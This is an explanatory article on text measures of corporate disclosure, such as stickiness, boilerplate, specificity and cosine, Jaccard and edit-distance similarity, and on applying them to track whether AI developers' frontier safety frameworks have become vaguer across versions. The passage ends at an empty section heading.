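# Measuring boilerplate, specificity and stickiness in corporate documents, and whether AI safety frameworks are becoming vaguer

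## What the measures are for and what vagueness means

Text measures of corporate disclosure are scores that a computer, or a person following a coding manual, assigns to company documents based on their wording. Accounting and finance researchers built most of them to check the common complaint that companies writing annual reports copy last year's text, borrow one another's phrases, qualify their statements and leave out the particulars. People now make a similar complaint about safety frameworks, a newer kind of document in which an AI developer says how it will test for, and respond to, catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these documents and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. The measures built for annual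 reports are an obvious starting point for the separate question of whether frameworks are getting vaguer from one version to the next.

### Annual reports and safety frameworks

The 10-K is the annual report that US public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the country's securities regulator. Item 1A, "Risk Factors", covers what the SEC calls the most significant risks to the company or its securities. The rule for this section, which FindLaw reproduces, discourages risks that "could apply generically to any registrant". A company that includes them anyway must put them at the end of the section, under the caption "General Risk Factors".

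Annual reports are numerous and long, so they are well suited to counting by computer. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) analyzes 75,991 of them, filed by 10,452 firms between 1996 and 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000 over that period. Repeated and standard wording also increased, while specific detail and readability declined.

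Safety frameworks are few and recent. Twelve developers published one after the AI Seoul Summit, a 2024 meeting of governments and AI companies. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated one during 2025. The frameworks go by different names, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

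Most of these documents rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer judges that a model needs stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. In an if-then commitment, the company promises to put certain protections in place if a model crosses a threshold. Stelling and colleagues say a framework should also commit the company to pausing development or deployment when it cannot achieve those protections. Vague wording can affect the condition, as in a promise of strict security for "highly capable" models, or the protections, as in a promise of "appropriate" security for models above a stated test score.

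### Why the wording now matters in law

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and to review it at least once a year (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). A company that makes a "material modification" must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but the company need only describe how it "approaches" each one. The law holds each company to the standards and methods in its own framework rather than prescribing them (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

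That arrangement gives a developer some reason to write vague promises, since they are harder to break. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

The European Union's rules are similar. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to attach a changelog to every update, describing how and why the framework changed, with a version number and a date. Signatories must reassess the framework at least every twelve months once a model is on the market, or sooner if they have reason to think it is inadequate. They must also give the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of each update within five business days. Signing is optional. In a statement published with the Future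 of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Code is also lenient about detail, requiring only a "high-level description" for several items.

A justification and a changelog both help a reader understand what happened to a framework, but neither has to list every commitment that changed. Checking whether the wording has loosened therefore requires comparing the texts. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) set out to measure unlisted changes by tracing commitments from version to version.

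The rules may still tighten. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat the level of detail in frameworks as a choice that California still has to make as it implements SB 53, and they point to similar laws in New York and Illinois. The Governor of California has announced recommendations that would go further by having the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are not yet law.

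### Seven properties of a text

Each word in this table names a different property, though writers on disclosure often use them interchangeably. All the examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stickiness | The share of a document carried over from the same company's previous version | "Our security team reviews access rights every quarter", printed in 2025 and again in 2026 |
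| Boilerplate | Standard wording that many companies share | "We are committed to developing AI safely and responsibly." |
| Specificity | How densely a text refers to particular names, places, dates and amounts; the specificity score is their number divided by the text's length | "On 3 March 2026 our Leeds office gave 12 testers access to the model." |
| Hedging | The use of words that lower the certainty or force of a statement, such as "may", "could" or "approximately" | "Testing could take approximately a month." |
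| Readability | How easily a reader can follow the text, which the usual formulas estimate from the length of sentences and words | Hard to read: "Operationalisation of countermeasures necessitates interdepartmental authorisation." |
| Obligation | How strongly a text binds the party that issues it | "We must stop training if the test fails." |
| Precision | How narrowly a text defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids | "We will revoke the user's access within 24 hours." |

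For a safety framework, vagueness is the degree to which the text leaves open which actions would count as keeping or breaking it. Precision is its near opposite. Specificity, stickiness and boilerplate are at best clues to vagueness. The Leeds sentence is full of particulars but contains no promise. A company can carry over a clear sentence from year to year as easily as a vague one, and if every developer adopted the same precise clause on incident reporting, that clause would be boilerplate but still clear.

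Obligation and precision apply to commitments. A commitment here is a statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". This range follows Zhu, who also counts plain statements of practice, such as "we test every model", as commitments of the highest strength, because policy documents routinely state standing rules in the present tense.

### Vaguer, weaker, narrower or gone

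Suppose that a developer's framework contains this sentence:

> We will give an outside laboratory at least 20 working days to test each new model for biological-weapons risks before release.

The next version could differ in several ways that all look, to a worried reader, like backsliding. The company might write:

> We will give a suitable outside party sufficient time to test each new model for biological-weapons risks before release.

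This is vaguer because, if the company hires a consultancy for three days, nobody can tell from the sentence whether it has kept its commitment. The obligation is as strong as before (the verb is still "will"), and the rule still covers each new model.

Now suppose the company keeps the original sentence but changes 20 working days to 5. The commitment is weaker because it requires less testing of every model, but anyone can still check it by counting the days. Changing "will give" to "may give" weakens it much further, because no conduct could then break it. On the strict definition, the sentence is still hardly vague, since the reader knows that it requires nothing of the company.

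A third revision might replace "each new model" with "each new model that users can download". Downloadable models get the same 20 days, but the rule no longer covers models that the company runs on its own servers. This narrower scope is also a weakening in everyday speech, and Zhu lists scope as one of six dimensions on which a change to a commitment can be material, along with the threshold or trigger, the actor, the strength of obligation, the scope of disclosure and the consequence. Separating narrowing from weakening is still useful, because a reader who checks only what the company promises to do, and not which models the promise covers, will miss the change.

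A company may also delete a commitment entirely. A measure that scores only the latest version cannot detect the deletion, because no wording remains to score. Companies also move material into companion documents, so a sentence missing from the new version has not necessarily been dropped. Zhu codes these relocations separately for that reason.

Real revisions mix these changes. For example, a company may extend a rule to more models while replacing its number with an adjective. Vagueness also hides the direction of the other changes. Because "sufficient time" might mean 30 days or 2, readers can't tell from the text alone whether the commitment has become weaker.

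How firm a commitment sounds is a poor guide to how vague it is. "We will spend at least one hour testing each model" is clear but requires almost nothing of the company. "We will never, under any circumstances, release a model that poses an unacceptable risk" sounds firm and contains no hedge word, but the company decides what is unacceptable and therefore whether it has complied. Stelling and colleagues found frameworks that rely on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. They also found "may consider" and "as appropriate" applied to decisions as large as pausing development. They acknowledge that such discretion may be pragmatic, given how uncertain the technology is. A company writing about abilities that no model yet has may not know which safeguard it will need. A vague sentence can therefore be honest, so measuring vagueness does not settle whether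 the company is to blame for it.

### Turning text into numbers

Most of the older measures begin by counting words. When two texts are compared, each becomes a vector, a row of numbers showing how often it uses each word that appears in either text. For example, "we will test every model" and "we may test every model" use six different words between them (we, will, may, test, every, model), so the first sentence becomes (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1) and the second becomes (1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1).

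Cosine similarity is a score from 0 to 1 for how far two texts use the same words in the same proportions. For vectors a and b the formula is

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

For the two sentences, the top line is 4 and each square root is √5, so the score is 4/5, or 0.8. That revision empties the promise. Revising the first sentence to "we will test every large model" only narrows it, and the score is 5/(√5 × √6), or about 0.91. Both scores measure only how much the vocabulary overlaps. Word order has no effect, so "every model we will test" scores 1 against the original. In a framework of several thousand words, changing one "will" to "may" leaves the score above 0.999.

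An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and counting n-grams restores some of the word order. "We will test every model" contains two 4-grams, "we will test every" and "will test every model". Changing "will" to "may" alters both, although the cosine similarity was 0.8. The results depend on n and on what counts as a match. Dyer and colleagues treat an 8-word phrase as sticky if it also appears in the firm's report from the year before, and a 4-word phrase as boilerplate if it is extremely common across firms in the same year. They then count all the words in any sentence that contains such a phrase. By that rule, "We may test every new model for biological hazards before release" is a sticky sentence if last year's version had "will", because the nine words after "may" are the same.

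Named entities are the particular people, organisations and places a text refers to, and most software also counts dates and amounts. A program tags them, and the specificity score is their number divided by the length of the text. In the invented commitment about outside testing, "20 working days" is an entity but "sufficient time" is not, so the score falls when the sentence gets vaguer. Adding the address of the company's head office would raise the score again without making the commitment more specific.

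The usefulness of any of these measures depends on its reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result. Word counts are reliable almost automatically. Human readers and language models are not, so researchers report how well they agree, often as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Zhu cites 0.667 as the lowest value that Krippendorff accepts for even tentative conclusions. Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property it is said to measure. A reliable score can still be invalid, since ten raters can agree perfectly because they all mistake hedging for vagueness. Zhu likewise treats agreement among codes assigned by language models as evidence that the procedure is repeatable, and looks for separate evidence that it is valid.

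### What a score would have to do

A score that tracks vagueness over time should rise when "20 working days" becomes "sufficient time". It should stay about the same when 20 days becomes 5, or when a rule is narrowed to cover only downloadable models, because neither change makes the rule vaguer and both probably need a different measure. A new layout or a longer introduction should not change the score either.

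Deletions are harder to deal with. If a framework has six precise commitments and four vague ones, and the company drops three of the precise ones, the vague share rises from 40% to 57% even though no remaining sentence has changed. Something like this happened in annual reports. Dyer and colleagues traced virtually all of the growth in length to three of 150 topics (fair value, internal controls and risk factors). Those topics, which tend to be repetitive and short of specifics, also did much to drive the other trends. An average over a whole document therefore mixes changes in how a company words its promises with changes in which promises it makes. Following each commitment from one version to the next separates the two, but takes much more work.

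The definition of vagueness also provides a way to test any proposed measure. Researchers can show informed readers two versions of the same commitment and ask which actions would break each one. The measure's score should be higher for the second version if readers find that question harder to answer for it, and unchanged if they don't.

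## Choosing the documents, versions and passages to score

A researcher comparing two versions of a commitment needs both texts. Annual reports are fairly easy to obtain and compare because companies file them in EDGAR, the SEC's public database, under section headings that the SEC prescribes. AI developers publish safety frameworks on their own websites, arrange them as they like and sometimes replace them without notice, so mistakes in collecting and cleaning the texts can look like changes in the frameworks.

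### Listing and storing every version

Zhu built each developer's version list from the company's own framework page and version history, then from announcement posts, and then from the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. Zhu used other people's trackers for leads, but never as the only evidence for a version. Zhu also didn't infer a missing version from a gap in the numbering, which is sensible because OpenAI went from "Beta" straight to version 2. Titles are also an unreliable way to identify versions, since Meta called its first document the Frontier AI Framework and its second the Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

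The collection has 43 framework files. They comprise 31 distinct versions, three Korean-language texts from the internet company Naver, and nine files that a developer put in place of an earlier one without changing the version label. This is the record up to September 2026:

| Developer | Versions | Earliest | Latest | Replaced under the same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | September 2023 | 3.4, July 2026 | 2 |
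| xAI | 5, including 2 drafts | February 2025 | June 2026 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | May 2024 | 3.1, April 2026 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | December 2023 | 2, April 2025 | 1 |
| Meta | 2 | February 2025 | 2, April 2026 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 2 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 1 |
| Naver | 2 | June 2024 | 2.0, July 2026 | 0 |
| Magic | 1 | July 2024 | July 2024 | 1 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, NVIDIA | 1 each | February 2025 | February 2025 | 0 |

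Only the seven developers with at least two versions can show a trend. Together they have 19 pairs of consecutive versions, eight of them Anthropic's, so an average over all pairs depends heavily on one company. The pairs also cover very different periods. xAI published its two drafts ten days apart, while Naver took two years to revise its framework.

Anyone scoring frameworks in December 2026 should check the developers' pages again for versions published since September. At least one supporting document has changed since then. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 19 October the company removed a completed goal from its Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes plans for a policy framework on the speed of AI research, which may soon be another document to collect.

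Most of the nine replacements only corrected typing errors, links or formatting, but Meta's went further. In March 2025 Meta cut several words from the statement of scope in version 1.1, so the framework no longer covered models that merely match the most capable ones. It also reworded the condition for withholding a model from release. Two researchers who downloaded "version 1.1" two months apart would have different rules under the same name. To guard against this, Zhu keeps every file as published, with its source and a hash, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. The hash changes if any character in the file does.

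Some texts are no longer available. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion to its main policy, has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three from its portal, so readers cannot check the changes it describes. Naver's 2024 framework remains available in English only as a summary page, which makes the 2026 version appear to add more commitments than it did.

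### Extracting and cleaning the text

Most frameworks are PDF files, and programs that convert PDFs to plain text make errors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which has 21 pages and a footer on each one after the cover, shows several of these problems. Extraction can leave invisible characters at both ends of every line, so a program comparing the text with an earlier version treats identical words as different. The central table continues over several pages, and extraction interrupts sentences in one column with text from the next column, the footnotes, the footer and the repeated table heading. A program that splits this text into sentences will produce fragments that Anthropic never wrote.

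Developers sometimes introduce such errors themselves. Microsoft's first file contained broken words, such as "thresh" for "threshold", which Microsoft corrected in a replacement file. The April 2025 file of OpenAI's framework has a hidden duplicate of one passage, so a word count includes that passage twice.

The contents page, footers and changelog should come out before scoring. The changelog matters most, because it grows with every version and repeats old entries word for word. In the 3.4 file it fills most of the last four pages. Anthropic explains there that in October 2024 it replaced some specifics of its testing method, such as a "6× buffer" and the use of 1% of computing power for part of the testing, with more general requirements. A program that counts numbers in the whole file will count these figures as details of the current policy, although Anthropic removed them nearly two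 years earlier.

The scored text should include footnotes, because they can change what the main text means. In version 3.4, one threshold refers to a "small number" of leading specialists, and only a footnote explains that this means, for example, hundreds. Zhu found that a footnote weakened OpenAI's version 2 by saying that certain models derived from a less capable one will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

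There are so few frameworks that a person can compare each extracted file with the original. Zhu also checked the files against nine passages that Stelling and colleagues had quoted with page numbers, and all nine matched.

### Why annual reports tolerate more errors

Researchers who study annual reports usually want one section, such as Item 1A on risk factors, and need a program to find where it starts and ends. *Utilizing Pre-trained Language Models and Large Language Models for 10-K Items Segmentation* (Lu, Chien and colleagues, 2025) tested several programs on a sample of 3,737 reports in which trained students had marked the sections. Each program received an F1 score, which combines the share of the lines it assigned to a section that belonged there with the share of the section's lines that it found. A perfect score is 1. On four commonly studied sections, hand-written search rules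 scored about 0.90 and the best language model about 0.98.

Programs can fail to extract sections even when reports use standard headings, because companies sometimes mislabel or misplace them. One company labelled Item 9A as Item 14, and another put part of its Item 8 after Item 15. Every program that Lu and colleagues tried made mistakes on these reports. Earlier researchers lost many more filings. Brown and Tucker (2011) extracted 73% of the management discussions they wanted, and Campbell and colleagues (2014) extracted 65% of three sections.

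Large samples make such errors tolerable. Dyer and colleagues had about 4,200 reports a year, so an extraction error that raises one report's score by 5 points raises that year's average by about 0.001. The same error in one of twelve frameworks raises their average by about 0.4. If a developer has only two versions, the same error in one of them produces a 5-point trend on its own.

Averaging does not remove errors that are related to what is being measured. If a program fails more often on oddly formatted reports, and the companies that produce them also write differently, a larger sample will not correct the result.

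Many researchers delete tables from annual reports because most contain only figures. Lu and colleagues warn that this can also remove ordinary text, and in Anthropic's policy it would remove the thresholds and the company's planned safeguards. Their method of extracting sections is worth copying because it prevents a language model from changing "may" to "will". The model gives only the number of the line where each section begins, and a separate program copies the text from the original.

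### Separating commitments from recommendations

Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it has safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a table with the company's own plans in one column and recommendations for the whole industry in the next. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

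The two columns need separate scores because they differ in style. The word "likely" appears eleven times in the recommendations and once in the company's plans. In eight of the eleven cases it qualifies what a safeguard would involve, as in "this will likely require". If a researcher scores the whole document for hedging, the change in score from version 2.2 to 3.0 will partly reflect the addition of advice to other companies. That addition has no bearing on whether Anthropic's own promises became vaguer, which is part of what people dispute about version 3.0.

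Anthropic explains in a footnote that the company's column is only an overview of commitments found elsewhere in the policy and in related documents. Scoring both the overview and the original commitments counts the commitments twice, while scoring only the overview can make a plan look vaguer than it is. For example, the table includes a plan to make the company's internal testers better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so, but gives no deadline. Anthropic had set a deadline of 1 January 2027 in the Roadmap, where it also specified which safeguards the goal covered and how it would assess success.

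### Commitments that move to another document

Anthropic says in version 3.0 of its policy that it will use separate documents for legal requirements that differ from the policy or go beyond it. If a commitment moves to one of those documents, anyone who collects only the policy will record it as deleted.

This happened in Zhu's own study. Version 2.2 included a commitment to develop plans for auditing the company's security program. Anthropic expected the audits to include independent validation of its risk assessments, checks on a sample of its controls, and testing by expert attackers. Version 3.0 omits the passage, and Zhu's study at first recorded it as removed. Repeat runs of the coding matched it to a passage in the Frontier Compliance Framework, which says that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed", and Zhu changed the entry to "relocated". The later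 passage is also more general than the original, so a researcher should record both the move and the change in wording.

The dates also need checking. The compliance document that Zhu could obtain dates from July 2026, five months after version 3.0 took effect. The edition in force in February is one of the three that Anthropic withdrew, so outsiders cannot confirm that it contained the audit commitment. For OpenAI's version 2, Zhu did not consult a companion document that appeared thirteen months later.

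A commitment can also move within a document. If a company turns one of its own rules into a recommendation for the industry, much of the wording may stay the same, and software that compares the versions will show little change. Zhu treats this as relocation too.

Companies may describe their changes elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, has a section on recent changes to the policy. Such accounts are useful for finding revisions, but their text should not go into the score.

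### Cutting the text and choosing a denominator

Text is easiest to split into sentences, but sentences often don't correspond to individual commitments. In version 3.0, Anthropic writes "We will:" once, followed by five bullet points. A program may treat the list as one long sentence, or as five sentences that contain no promise. Adding "We will" to the start of each bullet solves this problem.

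Zhu counts a sentence as a commitment only if its grammatical subject is the company or someone in a named role there. Descriptions of risk, definitions and other parties' duties do not count. Applied literally, this rule would miss important changes. For example, Google DeepMind once defined a threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" and later replaced the figures with "historical rates". The sentence is a definition and its subject is not the company, but it determines when the company has to act. Zhu did trace this change, but other researchers who adopt the rule should attach each threshold definition to the commitment that depends on it.

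Longer texts contain more of everything, so most scores divide a count by some measure of length. The choice of denominator can create a trend. Suppose a 5,000-word framework has 60 commitments, which contain all 90 of its names, numbers and dates. The next version keeps every sentence and adds 5,000 words of advice to the industry, with 30 more names, numbers and dates but no new commitments. The score falls from 18 to 12 per 1,000 words, but stays at 1.5 per commitment if only the names, numbers and dates in commitments are counted.

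Counting by commitment makes the average depend on how a company divides up its promises. If it splits one commitment with three dates into three commitments with one date each, the average number of dates per commitment falls, although the company has promised the same things. Zhu's main result also depends on the unit. The share of important changes that companies failed to identify clearly is 64% by commitment and 49% by section.

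Stickiness here is the share of the new version's words that are carried over from the old one. It falls when a company adds material, even if the old text is unchanged. If a company keeps all 4,000 words of its old framework and adds 4,000 new ones, stickiness is 50%, whereas dividing by the old version's length would give 100%.

A sound default is to score the commitments that appear in both versions, matched one to one, and to list additions, deletions and relocations separately. Adding a whole-document score can show how much the choice of passages affects the result.

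### Decisions to fix before scoring

Each of these choices can raise or lower a score, so researchers should write down their answers before they compute one.

1. Which developers are included, what is the cut-off date, and do drafts, translations and replaced files count as versions?
2. Which companion documents will the researcher search for relocated commitments, and how close in date must they be to the revision?
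3. Which parts of each file come out, and which footnotes, tables and appendices stay?
4. Who will compare the extracted text with the original?
5. Will recommendations to other companies have their own score?
6. What counts as one commitment, especially in lists and threshold definitions?
7. What is the denominator, and which alternative will appear beside it?
8. How will the averages treat commitments that exist in only one of the two versions?

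## Measuring how much text is carried over from the previous version

Once a researcher has two clean versions of a framework, the easiest thing to measure is how much of the old text is still in the new one. The usual methods come from linguistics and computer science, and accounting researchers have applied them to annual reports since at least 2011. They measure how much a company has edited its text. Whether the edits made its promises vaguer is a separate matter, as a single changed word can show. Suppose a developer's framework contains this sentence:

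> We will pause training until safeguards are in place.

The next version has this one instead:

> We may pause training until safeguards are in place.

The company no longer has to pause, but eight of the nine words are the same.

### Scoring one changed word

The cosine similarity of the two sentences is 8/(√9 × √9), or 0.89, because each has nine different words and they share eight.

Jaccard similarity depends only on which words appear, however often:

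Jaccard similarity = number of different words in both texts / number of different words in either text

The sentences share eight words and use ten between them, so the score is 0.80.

Edit distance is the smallest number of operations needed to turn one text into another. An operation inserts, deletes or (in most versions) replaces a word or a character. Replacing "will" with "may" takes one operation on words, or four on characters. Dividing the distance by the length of the texts and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score.

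The 8-word rule that Dyer and colleagues use gives a very different answer. By that rule, the median 10-K is 67% sticky. The pausing sentence contains only two 8-word phrases, and both include its second word, so changing that word makes the whole sentence count as new. If both versions had ended with the same extra word, the sentence would have counted as carried over.

In a long document, even many such edits barely lower the cosine similarity. Suppose a framework uses "the" 400 times, "and" 300 times, "will" 60 times and "may" 20 times. If the company replaces every "will" with "may", the cosine similarity for these four words is about 0.99, because the counts for "the" and "and" are much larger. Including the other, unchanged words would bring the score closer to 1. Jaccard similarity is even less sensitive. If the company changes only the pausing sentence, and "will" and "may" both appear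 elsewhere in both versions, the score is exactly 1.

Researchers often delete very common words so that they don't dominate the comparison, but this is risky with commitments. Before sorting annual reports into topics, Dyer and colleagues removed words including "will", "may" and "shall". Removing the same words from the two pausing sentences would make them identical.

### Matching sentences before comparing them

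Reordering causes the opposite problem by making edit distance too high. Suppose a framework contains "We test every model. We publish the results." and the next version swaps the two sentences. Turning one eight-word text into the other takes six word replacements, although the company has changed nothing of substance. Cosine and Jaccard similarity both stay at 1.

Aikawa and Yoshida (2026), in *Assessing Post-Reform Changes in Risk Disclosure Quality*, which reports a small fall in stickiness after Japan's 2019 disclosure reform, avoid the problem by matching sentences first:

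1. Split both versions into sentences.
2. Compute the edit distance, in characters, between every old sentence and every new one.
3. Pair the sentences one to one so that the total distance is as small as possible. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such matching problems, finds the best set of pairs.
4. Count every character of any sentence without a partner as an edit.

The score is then

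stickiness = 1 − (edits within pairs + characters in unpaired sentences) / (characters in both versions)

The swapped sentences score 1. The pausing sentence scores about 0.96, since the company made 4 edits and the two versions total 105 characters, including spaces and full stops.

This formula can hide the deletion of a commitment. Changing one sentence into another never takes more edits than the longer one has characters, but the denominator includes the characters of both, so two unrelated sentences of equal length score at least 0.5. A bad match also always counts as less change than leaving both sentences unpaired. If a company deletes a commitment to outside audits and adds a sentence about its values, the program may pair the two, and the deletion will look like heavy editing. To prevent this, a researcher can set a minimum similarity and treat any pair below it as one deletion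 and one addition.

Carried-over text is harder to detect when it has been reworded. *When Firms Open Up* (2022) uses a language model to turn each sentence into a row of numbers that reflects its meaning, then compares the rows by cosine similarity. It tests this on a sentence from the mining company Anglo American about lockdowns putting pressure on its operations. A paraphrase of the sentence scores 0.83 with the language model but only 0.50 with word counts. Inserting "did not" reverses the meaning, and that version scores 0.70 with the language model and 0.93 with word counts. The language model correctly scores the paraphrase above the contradiction, but only by 0.13, so a looser paraphrase might well score below a contradiction.

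The method in *When Firms Open Up* also misses deletions. It finds the closest match in the old document for each sentence in the new one, then averages the similarity scores. If a company deletes one commitment and changes nothing else, every remaining sentence still has a perfect match, so the average is 1. Repeating the comparison from old to new will reveal the missing sentence.

### What changes in annual reports have predicted

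*Large-Sample Evidence on Firms’ Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications* (Brown and Tucker, 2011) applies cosine similarity to management's discussion and analysis, the section of the 10-K in which managers explain the company's results. Brown and Tucker reasoned that this section is probably uninformative if it hardly changes after the business has changed a lot. Their modification score is higher when the section differs more from the previous year's.

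Companies with larger economic changes modified the section more, which suggests that the score partly reflects real news. Share prices also responded more strongly to 10-Ks with higher scores, but analysts' revisions to their earnings forecasts were not linked to the score. Over the decade that Brown and Tucker studied, modification scores fell even as the sections grew longer. The price response also weakened, and they took this as a sign that the section had become less useful.

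Word-count methods tend to rate long documents as too similar, so measured change can fall just because companies write more. Brown and Tucker adjusted their score for document length. Such an adjustment generally estimates the usual score for documents of a given length and subtracts it. That is feasible with thousands of annual reports, but 19 pairs of consecutive safety frameworks are too few for a reliable estimate. Comparing frameworks sentence by sentence largely avoids the problem.

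Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, came to a different conclusion about whether the changes were useful. They collected US companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 and compared each with the report for the same period a year earlier. They used cosine similarity, Jaccard similarity, edit distance and a simpler measure based on the "Track Changes" function in Microsoft Word. For the simpler measure, they added up the words in all insertions, deletions and changes and divided by the combined length of the two documents. They then rescaled the result so that 1 means identical:

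c = (words added + words deleted + words changed) / (words in old version + words in new version)

simple similarity = (largest c in the sample − c) / largest c in the sample

The rescaling makes each score depend on the rest of the sample. Adding one completely rewritten framework to a small collection could raise the score of every other framework. Typical values also differ widely between measures. For the same set of reports, cosine similarity averaged 0.87 and simple similarity averaged 0.15, and the correlation between the two was only 0.19. A score of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states which measure was used and what values are typical for it.

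Cohen and colleagues then tested whether the scores predicted share prices. Each month they sorted companies into five groups by similarity. Their hypothetical portfolio bought shares in the group that had changed its reports least and bet against the group that had changed them most. It added each company in the month after a report came out and held the position for three months. When larger companies had more weight, the portfolio earned 34 to 58 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a month more than standard risk factors would predict, or up to about 7% a year. With equal weights it earned 18 to 45 basis points a month.

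Prices hardly reacted when the reports came out. The difference built up over the following months and did not reverse. Cohen and colleagues attribute this pattern to investors not comparing this year's text with last year's. Two results support that explanation. The effect was weaker for companies whose investors more often downloaded both years' reports, and it was concentrated among companies whose reports made no explicit comparisons with earlier periods.

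The paper's best-known figure, a return of up to 188 basis points a month, applies only to changes in the risk-factor section. Cohen and colleagues call their section-level results suggestive rather than definitive. Changes in passages about lawsuits or about the chief executive and chief financial officer also predicted unusually large differences in returns. Companies edited management's discussion most, but changes there predicted only 11 to 22 basis points a month, so the amount of editing was a poor guide to which section's changes best predicted returns.

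One of their examples is Baxter International, which makes medical products. In its report for 2008, Baxter warned of possible "additional charges" related to its Colleague infusion pump. Its report for 2009, published in February 2010, warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments", but its share price barely moved. In late April and early May, the press reported stricter regulation of such pumps and then a recall of Baxter's, and the shares fell by more than 20% in about two weeks.

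### Later tests of the result

*When Firms Open Up* broadly confirmed the US result with word counts, finding 23 basis points a month, and got 41 when it matched sentences by meaning. In 30 other countries, word counts gave 29 and sentence matching gave 71. Reports outside the US have no fixed structure, and the paper suggests that companies there more often rephrase sentences without adding information, which would explain why sentence matching helped more.

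Nguyen and Shim (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, ranked the 1,000 largest US stocks by the Jaccard similarity of their reports from 1995 to 2025. The third of stocks whose reports changed most underperformed all 1,000 together by about 1.5% a year, and the third whose reports changed least outperformed them by 1.4%. The gap was wider after 2014, when the original sample ended. Nguyen and Shim work for Research Affiliates, an asset manager with a commercial interest in such strategies, so independent confirmation would be stronger evidence.

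*What Useful Alphas?* (2026) examined published return anomalies, patterns in share prices that seem to let investors earn unusually high returns. Among larger US stocks after 2005, the median anomaly earned only about 7 basis points a month before trading costs. This gives reason to doubt that large returns from any published pattern will last, though it doesn't refute *Lazy Prices*.

Whether investors can still profit matters little for safety frameworks. The studies give fairly good evidence that small changes in wording can contain news that most readers miss, but no evidence that the changed passages were vaguer. Baxter's new warning, for example, was bad news but more specific than the old one.

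### Similarity has no direction

Cosine similarity, Jaccard similarity and edit distance give the same result whichever text comes first, so changing "may" to "will" scores the same as changing "will" to "may". The table shows how five revisions of the pausing sentence would score.

| New wording | Effect on the commitment | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| We **may** pause training until safeguards are in place. | The company no longer has to pause | 0.89 |
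| We will pause training until **firewalls** are in place. | Clearer, because it names the safeguard | 0.89 |
| We will pause training until **protections** are in place. | Almost none | 0.89 |
| **Where appropriate,** we will pause training until safeguards are in place. | Vaguer, because the company decides when the promise applies | 0.90 |
| Until safeguards are in place, we will pause training. | None | 1.00 |

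The revision that makes the sentence vaguer scores slightly higher than the one that makes it clearer. Baxter's revised warning scores 0.87 against the original, so it would be hard to tell apart from any of the first four.

In annual reports, low similarity predicted poor returns because most of the changes were bad news. Cohen and colleagues classified the changes by tone and found that 86% were negative, while the other 14% predicted gains. They suggest that lawsuits partly explain the imbalance, since shareholders sue companies more often for leaving out bad news than good news. *The Positive Similarity of Company Filings and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, by Quantpedia, a vendor of trading research, reports a similar reversal for positive language alone. Companies that changed such language most earned 14.58% a year, compared with 9.11% for those that changed it least.

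Edits to annual reports are mostly bad news, but the same may not be true of safety frameworks. Lawsuits encourage companies to add warnings to their annual reports, and a developer revising a promise about testing faces no close equivalent. A framework with a similarity of 0.7 to its previous version might have gained ten deadlines or lost ten.

### When unchanged text is good news

Regulators and researchers usually treat stickiness in annual reports as a fault. A 10-K describes a particular year, so repeating last year's text after a merger or a large loss suggests that managers have left something out. A commitment, however, is meant to bind the company in later years. If "We will pause training until safeguards are in place" appears word for word in four consecutive versions, the company has kept the obligation through three revisions.

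A developer that repeats all its firm commitments can therefore have the same high stickiness as one that repeats a page of vague ones. Unchanged text can also be a problem in a framework if the technology has advanced, for example when a company keeps a test that its models have already passed. Nor does unchanged wording prove that a company's conduct has stayed the same. Nguyen and Shim note that similarity scores gave little warning of trouble at Enron or WorldCom, because companies that commit fraud try to hide their problems.

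A researcher who gives a stickiness score for a framework should therefore also describe what text the company carried over, or at least report separate scores for commitments and for everything else.

### Finding the passages to read

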